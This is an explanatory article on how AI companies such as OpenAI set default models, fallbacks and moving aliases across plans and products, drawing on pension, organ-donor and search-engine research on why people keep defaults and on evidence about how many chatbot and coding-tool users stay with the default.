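# Default AI models: how labs choose them and why default settings matter for safety

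## What counts as a default model

A default model is the AI model that answers when the user or customer hasn't chosen one. Companies that build AI chatbots usually offer more than one model. In early December 2026, a subscriber on a Pro plan of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could choose among GPT-6.2, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol in a menu called the model picker, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Someone who never opens the menu gets a model that OpenAI picked. An opt-in model answers only if someone selects it, enables it or applies for it.

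OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) traces a similar figure, "more than one billion active users", to a company announcement of 31 July, but that figure counted ChatGPT together with OpenAI's other products. Neither figure is broken down by subscription plan. The default model depends on the plan, so nobody outside the company can say how many people each default reaches.

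Variants are models that one company offers side by side, often under a shared version number, and that differ in strength, speed and price. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents three: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a balanced model for everyday work; and Luna, which is fast and cheap. TechRepublic reported that after price cuts in July 2026, developers paid $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Terra and 20 cents for Luna.

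A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before answering, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. A thinking level sets how much of that work the model does. In late 2026, ChatGPT's levels ran from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. Choosing a level used to be much the same as choosing a model, since separate models handled quick and slow answers. In August 2026, OpenAI began giving Plus and Pro subscribers one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both kinds of answer. The Pro level still uses a different model.

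Finally, a programming interface, or API, lets a developer's own software send requests to a model without going through the chatbot at all.

### Newest, strongest, recommended, only

A company's default model can be older than its latest release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, subscribers could use them immediately in Work and Codex, according to *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster* (Gangwar, 2026). Work is the part of ChatGPT for professional tasks, and Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing software. Chat, where ordinary conversations happen, stayed on the GPT-5.6 models for another two weeks. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI scheduled GPT-6 Sol to reach paying users from 7 October and GPT-6 Luna to reach free users from 8 October.

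The default usually isn't the strongest model either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* described a third variant, GPT-6 Astra, as the most intelligent model in the world, suited to the most demanding projects, and Sol and Luna as faster and more affordable. Sol then became the default for paying users in Chat, while Astra was available only at the Pro level, on the more expensive plans. Other companies have made similar choices. In December 2025, Google made Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper Gemini 3 model, the default in the Gemini app. During 2025, free users of Anthropic's Claude started on Sonnet, the middle of the company's three model sizes.

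A recommendation also differs from a default because the user has to act on it. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recommended a new variant, GPT-5-codex, for coding-focused work in Codex. The variant was the default for code review and for tasks running on OpenAI's servers, but programmers working on their own machines had to select it. A few months earlier, OpenAI had recommended o3-pro for hard questions where reliability mattered more than speed, and users always had to select that model themselves.

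ChatGPT's Free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, are awkward cases for the definition. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Luna the default model for both, but users on these plans cannot select any other model in Chat. They can press the Think button for a slower, more careful answer, but that also comes from Luna. They can also pay for a higher plan or switch to a competitor. Luna still meets the definition because it answers when users make no choice.

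This matters for any conclusion about the default effect, which is the rise in an option's take-up caused by making it the default while all options stay available. Where there is only one option, there is no such effect to measure, so we would learn very little about inertia from evidence that nearly all Free users in Chat now use Luna. In December 2025, by contrast, Gizmodo reported that Free and Go users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking. Those users had a default in the full sense, so we could learn something about inertia from their choices.

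### One company, many defaults

There is no such thing as "OpenAI's default model", then, except as shorthand. The plan is only the first thing that changes the answer.

The default also depends on the product. In late 2026, a person with a free account got Luna in Chat and Terra in Codex, according to OpenAI's listing. Models with the same name can also differ between products. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released for Chat in August was tuned for everyday conversation and available only there, while Work and Codex kept the earlier version. Spoken conversations use a separate set of models. Under rules that OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026, Go subscribers talk to GPT-Live-1 mini, and Plus and Pro subscribers talk to the full GPT-Live-1.

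In a company or university account, the models a user gets can depend on an administrator as well as OpenAI. Administrators of Business and Enterprise workspaces may control which models members can use, and a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol is unavailable in Work and Codex in an Enterprise workspace until the workspace owner enables it. Sometimes the customer also sets the default, so an employee who hasn't chosen a model gets the one the employer chose. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI let Enterprise customers make the small GPT-5.4 mini the default for Auto, a setting in which a router decides which model answers each message.

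A developer's API request normally has to name a model, so the developer also sets a default, in this case for everyone who uses the developer's app. Those people may see no model picker and may not know which company's model they are using. On a far larger scale, Apple passes some requests from its software to ChatGPT, including some questions people ask Siri. 9to5Mac reported that those requests switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with iOS 26, a change that Siri users would have had little reason to notice.

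A fallback model takes over when a user reaches a usage limit or when a safeguard blocks the model they selected. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours with GPT-5.5, after which their chats moved to a smaller "mini" version until the limit reset. A fallback is in effect a second default for heavy users, and it can be a model that users cannot select themselves. From March 2026, OpenAI moved paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, which never appeared in the model picker.

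Companies don't have to switch users to a weaker model automatically. When Codex users reached 90% of their five-hour limit in late 2025, OpenAI offered them the choice of switching to a cheaper model. In September 2026 it went further with voice conversations and ended the automatic switch to the mini model for Plus and Pro users. Offering a choice keeps users informed, while removing the fallback keeps quality constant but causes an interruption. An automatic fallback avoids the interruption, but users may be talking to a weaker model when they are relying on the product most.

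Users also can't always be sorted into those who chose a setting and those who kept the default, because one person may do both on different devices. Under GPT-5.5, ChatGPT's Thinking mode used the "Standard" thinking time for every query until the user changed it, and then saved the new preference. But OpenAI noted that a setting chosen on the website did not carry over to the phone.

### Moving aliases and pinned models

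Even a user who opens the picker may select a moving alias, a name such as "Latest" that the provider can point at a new model without the user doing anything. A pinned model, by contrast, is a specific named version that stays the same until the provider retires it.

APIs commonly offer a short model name that follows the provider's updates and a longer one, often containing a date, that stays with one version. A developer who uses the short name gets improvements without editing any code, but a program they tested in March may be running on a different version in June. The longer name gives steadier behaviour, but the developer has to plan for the provider withdrawing that version.

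Choosing a named version in ChatGPT protects a user from being moved to the next generation of model, but not from changes within a generation. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. A year earlier, it had released a new version of o4-mini under the existing name, then withdrew it within a week because its monitoring had detected more content flags.

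The protection also ends when a lab retires a model, meaning it removes the model from a product or API. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued on successor models, including GPT-5.3 Instant.

People who never use the model picker are in the same position as someone who chose "Latest". In 2026, a free user who did nothing was switched from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* covered the May switch. Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after that switch.

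### ChatGPT in October and December 2026

The rules for ChatGPT's Chat tab in late October 2026, set out in an earlier edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, illustrate all of these points. The table shows which model would answer each of four people who opened ChatGPT on the same day and typed the same question, and what had changed by early December.

| User | Late October 2026 | Early December 2026 |
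|---|---|---|
| On the Free plan | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna, though press reports point to GPT-6 Luna |
| Paying, set to "Latest" | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 where it has arrived, otherwise GPT-6 Sol |
| Paying, had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| On the $200 Pro plan, weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance used up | GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium | GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium |

The second and third users may well have been using the same model in September, GPT-5.6 Sol. One had it because "Latest" pointed to it, and the other had selected it by name. Their conversations would not have shown this difference. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved the user on "Latest" to the new model at the same thinking level and left the other on GPT-5.6 Sol.

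The December column reflects another switch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the next generation, on 17 November. About a week later, it began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to Chat. Europa Press' headline, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026), described this version as optimised for everyday conversation. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, listed gains in image understanding, following instructions and web research.

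Because the company's rollout was gradual, "Latest" pointed to GPT-6.2 for accounts with the updated picker and to GPT-6 for accounts with the older one. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra was available in Work and Codex, but the Pro level in Chat still used GPT-6 Pro, which runs on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers could not find GPT-6 Pro while GPT-6.2 was selected and had to go through "Latest" to reach it.

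As of December, the fourth user, who pays $200 a month for Pro, drops to GPT-5.6 on reaching the weekly limit. Someone on the much cheaper Plus plan who has left the setting on "Latest" gets GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. The Pro subscriber can select another available model, but has to notice the switch first.

The first row is harder to settle. 华尔街见闻 reported that GPT-6 Luna would gradually replace GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users from 8 October, and *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) also reported that GPT-6 was going to everyone. Yet in December an OpenAI help page still named GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for both plans. Some of that text looks left over from August, since it describes the model as "becoming" the default, so it seems more likely that OpenAI didn't fully revise the page. But OpenAI had rewritten neighbouring sentences to cover GPT-6.2 and left these in place, so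 a slow or incomplete rollout remains possible.

This would be good to know because GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna performed differently in OpenAI's own safety tests. On a test of whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734. 华尔街见闻 highlighted this decline, which appears in OpenAI's October safety report.

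## Why people keep defaults: the evidence from outside AI

A gap between two models' safety scores matters more if most people stay with whichever model they are given. Researchers studied this inertia long before chatbots, in company pension plans and organ donor registers, and later in search engines. They found that more people usually end up with an option when it is the default, sometimes far more. They still disagree about why this happens, how large the effect is on average and how much of it lasts.

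### Pensions and organ donors

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on a US employer that had begun enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, the standard American workplace pension, unless they opted out. Previously, new employees had to apply to join. According to White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when it wasn't. Employees could join or stay out under both rules, so the 36-point difference is strictly a default effect.

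Two years later, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. They told some to imagine moving to a state where nobody is a donor without signing up, and others to imagine one where everybody is a donor unless they decline. A third group had to choose with no default. When people had to sign up, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they declined and 79% when there was no default.

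When people were simply asked whether they would donate, 79% said yes. Making them donors automatically added only three points, which could easily be chance in a sample of that size. Compared with making them non-donors by default, it added 40 points. Most of these people were willing to donate, so the default mattered mainly when they had to change it to become donors.

Johnson and Goldstein found an even wider gap between European countries. Where people had to register as organ donors, the share who had consented ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Where the law presumed consent, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. A Dutch campaign sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of under 16 million, but the consent rate did not change.

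The consent rate in a presumed-consent country includes everyone who has never thought about organ donation. Donation rates differed much less between presumed-consent and explicit-consent countries than consent rates did. After allowing for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 under explicit consent, an increase of about 16%. Another group, whose data covered more of Eastern Europe, estimated an increase of 56%.

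Adding people to an organ donor register does not save lives by itself. Families can object, doctors may hesitate to act on consent that was never explicitly given, and an organ may not suit any waiting patient. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many, and urged governments to invest in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

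### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is effort. They can keep a default without doing anything, but to leave it they have to fill in a form or work out which alternative is better. If effort is the main cause, more people should stay when leaving gets harder, and few should stay against their wishes when leaving takes one click. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and objections should have fallen when it later required a notarised statement instead.

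Participants in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment could change their answer with a single click, so paperwork can't explain the 40-point gap. The effort of deciding might still explain it, since the decision required people to think about their own death, which few enjoy.

Economists measure the effort of opting out in dollars by estimating how high the cost would have to be for keeping the default to make sense. For pension savers, Choukhmane estimates about $250. Previous studies estimated thousands of dollars, which is hard to believe when opting out takes only a short form. Choukhmane's estimate is lower because, in the model, workers who don't contribute now can make up for it later by contributing more, so they lose less by delaying.

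People may also keep a default through inattention, because they don't notice the choice or never think about it when acting would be easy. They will then stay even when switching is free and they would prefer the alternative. A well-timed reminder should move many of them, even though switching is no easier than before, but it should do little for someone who has already decided that switching isn't worth the trouble. Procrastination is similar, except that the person knows about the choice and keeps putting it off, like an employee who always plans to join the pension plan next week. A deadline should help that employee more than information would.

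People may also read the default as advice. An employee may assume the company chose a sensible savings rate, and a phone owner that the manufacturer picked a good browser. If so, the effect should depend on trust. If the employer announced that it had picked the savings rate by tossing a coin, fewer people should keep it, even though the form to change it would be just as long. One experiment found weaker default effects among people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice.

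Finally, people may treat the default as something they already have. They then judge each alternative by what they would gain and lose by switching, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. If this explanation is right, describing an option as the current arrangement should make it more attractive, even if the description is arbitrary. Researchers have found this effect by labeling one of several policies the "status quo." Someone who has lived with an option for a year should also resist a change more than a newcomer would.

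These causes can all affect the same decision, which makes them hard to separate afterwards. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, tried to distinguish them across the published research. Two trained coders read descriptions of earlier experiments and rated how far each design was likely to involve advice, effort or a sense of possession. Default effects were larger in experiments rated higher for advice and possession, but not in those rated higher for effort.

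Effort may still matter. The coders judged other people's experiments from written descriptions, and few of those experiments had made opting out harder for some participants than for others. None tested a change like Chile's switch from a tick-box to a notary. The result for possession also lost statistical significance under a more cautious calculation.

### The average effect and the dispute about it

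Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out defaults with opt-in ones. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out defaults raised take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations (a measure called *d*). It divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them, so researchers can compare results measured on different scales.

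As in the organ donor experiment, the 27 points are the difference between the results under two opposite defaults. The researchers excluded comparisons between a default and a forced choice, so their average doesn't measure how far a default moves people from what they would have picked if asked.

The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive and ten were inconclusive. In two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. Effects were larger for purchases of products and services and smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people care less about which product they get. But the features the researchers examined left most of the variation unexplained. A company that sets a new default can expect it to attract users, but can't use this research to predict how many. White notes that recent studies have found smaller and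 less consistent default effects than early ones did.

Publication bias could explain part of that decline. Journals prefer successful experiments, so the average of published results may be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this, but the missing studies seemed to be ones with larger effects. Adding estimates for them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. The researchers urged caution because such checks work poorly when results vary this widely.

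A sharper challenge came from research on nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications on nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect size of 0.43. Within months, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data, correcting for publication bias, and reported an average of 0.04 (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022).

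That title overstates some of the paper's results. For all nudges together, the corrected data fitted "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well. For nudges that only provide information, the evidence against an effect was strong, with odds of about 34 to one. Defaults belong to a separate category of nudges that change the structure of a choice. The corrected average effect for that category was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the evidence was again inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the category's average rose to 0.23, and the odds were about three to one in favour of a real effect. The category includes other techniques, so none of these figures is a corrected estimate for defaults alone.

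In a second critical letter, Szászi and colleagues also put the average effect of nudges near zero. They warned against expecting large and consistent effects, but named defaults as an exception.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that neither the original average nor the corrected one means much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case from the dataset. A cafeteria served larger portions on some days, and customers ate more, with an effect size of 3.08. Customers who finished their main course all got the same score, which reduced the variation in scores and inflated the effect size. When measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect size was about 0.8. With either measure, an employer can learn little about pensions from an average that combines portion sizes with pension defaults.

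Replication Index also questions the corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that the true effects follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, results that bunch just above zero, with a long tail of large ones, imply that a matching set of negative results went unpublished. That may be right, but the published record would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a great deal and hardly any backfired.

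Part of this defence is weaker than it sounds. Replication Index calculates that even in the corrected models, the positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. But any bell curve centred on zero has a positive half, and nobody planning a nudge can be sure that its effect will be positive. Replication Index's more useful estimate is that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results should be significant again if someone repeated the study exactly.

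The evidence still supports a real effect for defaults in particular. The 27-point average is much less certain, and it is a poor predictor of how large the effect will be in any single product.

### What remains after several years

Madrian and Shea counted how many people joined a pension plan, but the purpose of joining is to have more money at retirement. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The policies applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

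The researchers first estimated the effect as early research would have done, by projecting first-year contributions forward and assuming that 85% of employees would accept the automatic increases. This suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. When they accounted for everything that happened later, the estimate fell by 77%, to 0.6% of income.

Much of the difference came from people without the default, many of whom narrowed the gap by joining the plan later or raising their contributions. Choi and colleagues cite Choukhmane's finding from 46 plans that, among workers who stay with their employer, automatic enrolment stops adding to total contributions after the first year. Job changes also undid a good part of the effect. Some employees left too early to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing workers withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

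Employees also accepted the automatic increases less often than expected. In a wider group of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third, but acceptance was around 60% in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample may have been more likely to notice the increases. If so, people left the default more often when something drew their attention to it, which is evidence that inattention is one reason people keep defaults.

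Nine firms is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger one could give a different number. Still, in both the pension and organ donor studies, the default had a large effect on the first thing researchers could count and a smaller effect on the outcome people cared about.

### Search engines

Search engines are a closer comparison for AI models than pensions are, because search engines are free, people use them every day, and switching takes a minute or so. Users also find it hard to judge whether a rival would have given them a better answer.

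Google pays phone makers such as Apple and Samsung, and browser developers such as Mozilla, to make its search engine the default. The US government challenged these agreements in *United States v. Google*, and in 2024 a US court found that Google had violated monopoly law in the search market, six years after a similar finding in the European Union, as ProMarket recounts. The payments are evidence that defaults affect which search engine people use, because a company has little reason to buy default placement if users would choose it anyway. They don't show whether users keep the default out of inertia or because they like the product.

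In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) modeled how people choose a search engine. In their model, the effort of switching, beliefs about quality and inattention can each keep someone with Google. They then ran a field experiment that changed US desktop users' circumstances in different ways to see which of the three mattered.

In a study by Allcott and colleagues, some Google users had to actively choose between search engines. This removed most of the effort of switching and made the decision impossible to overlook. Yet it raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the paper. The researchers concluded that the effort of switching plays a limited role in people's choice of search engine.

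The researchers paid other Google users to try Bing. Their opinion of it improved, and many preferred to keep using it. A third group had their default changed from Google to Bing, and many did not change it back, which Allcott and colleagues consider consistent with inattention.

Almost nobody chose Bing when asked, yet many people kept it when it became their default. Beliefs about quality explain most of this difference. People who have to choose pick the search engine they think is best, and most Google users think that is Google. The researchers write in ProMarket that Google is better, but by less than users think. Someone whose default changes may not notice, or may notice and find Bing good enough. So not everyone who stayed with Bing was necessarily inattentive, and the paid trial suggests that some would have learned to like it.

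Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing all of these obstacles would double Bing's share. Google would presumably still lead, since Bing starts far behind. The default effect accounts for only part of Google's advantage in this market.

If chatbot users behave in the same way, showing everyone a model picker would change little, because people would choose the model they already thought was best. Moving them to another model could have a much larger effect. The comparison is imperfect because people choosing between Google and Bing know both names and have opinions about them, while many chatbot users may have no opinion about the variants that one company offers. Separate evidence covers how many chatbot users stay with the default model.

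### One default, or a forced choice?

Instead of setting a default, a company can require people to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a 401(k) plan that required new employees to say whether they wanted to enrol. This requirement raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with the usual opt-in procedure. Three months after being hired, these employees had a pattern of savings that would have taken thirty months to emerge under opt-in. Many people who don't sign up under opt-in evidently want to save but are putting it off.

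Carroll and colleagues then worked out when each approach serves employees best. A forced choice is best when employees are strongly inclined to procrastinate and their preferences differ widely. Limited financial knowledge among employees strengthens the case for automatic enrolment.

Suppose an employer offers 100 new employees two savings plans. The wrong plan costs an employee $120 over the year, while working out which plan is right and filling in the form takes $30 worth of time and effort. Employees whose default is wrong would therefore gain by switching, but half of them put it off all year. The table gives the total cost to all 100 employees.

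| Situation | With a default | With a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| The default suits 90 people | $750 | $3,000 |
| The default suits 50 people | $3,750 | $3,000 |
| The default suits 50 people, and nobody procrastinates | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| The default suits 50 people, half of the rest procrastinate, and one in five people who choose gets it wrong | $4,350 | $5,400 |

When the default suits 90 of 100 employees, ten are in the wrong plan. Five of them switch, at a cost of $30 each, and five stay, at a cost of $120 each, for a total of $750. Requiring everyone to choose costs $30 each, or $3,000, even though 90 of them end up in the default plan anyway. When the default suits only half the employees, it costs $3,750, so requiring everyone to choose is cheaper. The two approaches cost the same when the default is wrong for 40 people.

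If people don't procrastinate, setting a default works better than forcing a choice even when preferences are evenly split, because the people it doesn't suit opt out. Forcing a choice also loses its advantage if many people choose badly, since everyone has to make the effort of deciding and a fifth still end up in the wrong plan.

Companies that offer AI models are in a situation similar to the one in the last row of the table. A new user might have to choose between Sol, Terra and Luna, names that mean nothing to most people. That favours a default, at least until users have tried the alternatives. Users' needs also vary. The same person may want a quick answer in the morning and a careful one in the afternoon, so a single choice made on the first day would soon be out of date.

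The example includes only losses to the person choosing, which is reasonable for a savings plan. But a chatbot's answers can also harm people who never used it, so a default that suits nearly every user could still be the wrong one once those people's losses are included.

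## How many AI users stay with the default model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT for everyone at once. Until then, most people had used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and anyone who wanted a reasoning model had to select one. The new default, GPT-5, came with a router that could automatically send hard questions to a reasoning model. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (reprinted in LatestLY, 2025).

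This is close to a natural experiment, in which researchers compare people's behavior before and after an outside event changes their circumstances. Users had no say in the change, and their questions can't have become much harder in a week. Most likely, many people had questions a reasoning model could help with but had never opened the menu to find one. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign that few people had used the old picker to upgrade from GPT-4o. In *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Alex Heath reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said many ordinary users were now seeing a reasoning model for the first time. If so, they probably hadn't avoided these models on purpose.

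OpenAI changed several other things that week, though. It had promoted GPT-5 for months, so some people must have tried the new features out of curiosity. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described how OpenAI also removed the older models, so people who preferred GPT-4o or the reasoning model o3 had to use GPT-5 instead. Plus subscribers could still select reasoning themselves in a shortened model picker, and some of the 24% will have done that rather than relied on the router. Usage limits had the opposite effect. According to The Decoder, paying customers at first had a much smaller allowance of reasoning requests than before. Altman announced higher limits on the same day as the figures, so the higher limits can't explain them. No group of users kept the old arrangement, so nobody can separate the router's effect from the effects of these other changes.

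Altman's figures also count people on a single day, so it is hard to tell how many never left the default. If the same 7% of Plus subscribers chose a reasoning model every day before the switch, 93% never chose one, but if a different 7% chose one each day, 49% did so over a week. The 24% also does not measure how many people accepted the new default, because the router sent only some questions to a reasoning model. The other 76% may have asked only easy questions.

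With those cautions, the Plus figures suggest that the default has a large effect. About 17 of every 24 subscribers who used reasoning on a given day after the switch would not have done so under the old arrangement.

### Who could have chosen GPT-4o

Heath, paraphrasing Turley, also wrote that the vast majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users used only the default model, but gave no percentage. In the full interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley described keeping the product simple "for the 90 percent" while giving power users the whole list of models. The phrase sounds like a figure of speech, but taken literally it would leave 70 million people in the other 10%. A group that size can protest loudly, as users did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, even when nearly everyone else keeps the default.

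OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT because most usage was on GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI did not define "users" in its announcement. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, took the word to mean all ChatGPT users, which is the natural reading. Most of those users were on the Free plan and could not select GPT-4o. The share among users who could select it is 0.1% divided by the proportion of users who had that option. OpenAI has not given that proportion, so the values in the first column below are assumptions.

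| Proportion of counted users who could select GPT-4o | Share of them who chose it each day |
|---|---|
| 100% (OpenAI counted only people with the option) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 4% |

Anything from 0.05% to 0.15% rounds to 0.1%, so the share in the 5% row could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT on more days than free users, so if OpenAI counted only people active on the day, a larger proportion of those counted had the option and a smaller share of those with the option took it. Workplace accounts could push the result the other way, because some paying users may not have had the option either. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, for example, workspaces get the newest models automatically but older ones only if someone turns on legacy access.

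Even 4% is a small share for a model that had been nearly everyone's default less than six months earlier. Users may have stayed with the new default out of inertia, or they may have come to like it, since OpenAI had tried to give GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the warmth that GPT-4o's admirers missed. A single figure for daily use isn't enough to separate these explanations.

### Coding tools

Programmers are more likely than most ChatGPT users to know what the alternatives are, and they can often switch with one command. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. Effort is a setting rather than a model, but users faced the same kind of decision, since they could still choose high. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed out that users could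 change the setting at any time and that their choice would carry over to the next session.

After some users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector to show users they could change the effort level. Most users kept the medium default anyway, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company restored the higher default on 7 April.

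This is the best available evidence of a default effect in an AI product, because everyone had access and Anthropic had repeatedly reminded them of it. Some people may have kept medium because they preferred it. In Anthropic's tests it was only slightly less intelligent on most tasks and much faster, and it used less of a subscriber's allowance. If few of the same people went back to medium once high was the default again, most of them had probably been following the default both times. Anthropic doesn't say how many went back, or how many people it meant by "most".

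Other coding tools don't let every user choose a model. In June 2026, GitHub made Auto, which picks a model for each task, the only option on the Free and Student plans of Copilot, its coding assistant (*Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026). Users on these plans can't choose another model, so, like ChatGPT's free users, they can't be used to measure inertia.

Administrators of organisations' GitHub Copilot accounts can see which models their staff use. Since March, their reports have listed each request handled by Auto, Copilot's automatic model selection, under the name of the model that answered it (GitHub, *Copilot usage metrics now resolve auto model selection to actual models*, 2026). This is useful for audits, but each model's total now combines requests from people who selected it with requests that Auto assigned to it, so administrators can't tell from the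 total how many people chose the model.

Jordan Topoleski reports in *CFOs and the new economics of AI* that 84% of power users of Cursor, another coding tool, work with more than one model each week. The figure leaves out ordinary users, and Cursor has a commercial reason to emphasise it because it sells access to many companies' models.

A default model can serve most users without handling most usage, because a few heavy users can account for much of it. Dan Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that over four weeks in 2026, the top 10% of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, and that the most engaged users chose different models from everyone else. If everyone in the top 10% picked a model and everyone else kept the default, the default would serve 90% of users but handle only a little over a third of the tokens.

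Employers' bills give less direct evidence of how many users stay with the default. For *The Pulse*, Gergely spoke to engineers at 15 businesses in 2026. At one of them, a software company of about 2,000 people, changing the default model had cut costs by 30%. If the new model cost half as much as the old one and the engineers worked as before, 60% of the company's original spending on models must have moved to it. Even if the new model was free, 30% must have moved. If the old model was still available, a good part of the company's work was done with the new default even though engineers could have switched back.

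At a larger company, the internal coding tool resets to Claude Sonnet every time it starts, so engineers who prefer the more expensive Opus have to keep reselecting it. Engineers should be more likely to keep the default there than in Claude Code, where users have to choose only once.

Broader market data don't establish how common it is for users to stay with the default model. Jellyfish, an analytics company whose figures cover 276,000 engineers, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 gained more than 11% in share across coding tools. Engineers may have chosen the model themselves, or their tools or employers may have made it the default.

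### Buyers who choose for themselves

OpenRouter is a marketplace that resells API access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly people building applications, who can change models by editing one line of code. Unless they make that edit, they stay on the old model, whereas ChatGPT usually moves users to the new one automatically.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its public rankings. They estimated each model version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price, then calculated its share of that week's revenue from all paid models. They counted a version as "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it arrived. Since customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version,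 they measured its decline from the fourth week. Twelve weeks after that, the median frontier version had lost half its revenue share, and after a year it had lost about 96%.

A model's share can fall without customers leaving it, because new customers may start with newer models. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end earned only 8% less than before. But existing customers were also switching. When the researchers looked within individual applications, 277 in all, they found that frontier versions lost about 5% of their share each week, compared with 7% across the platform.

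Even these customers took time to adjust to changes in the available models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes five and a half weeks, because developers have to test a new model and adapt their programs to it.

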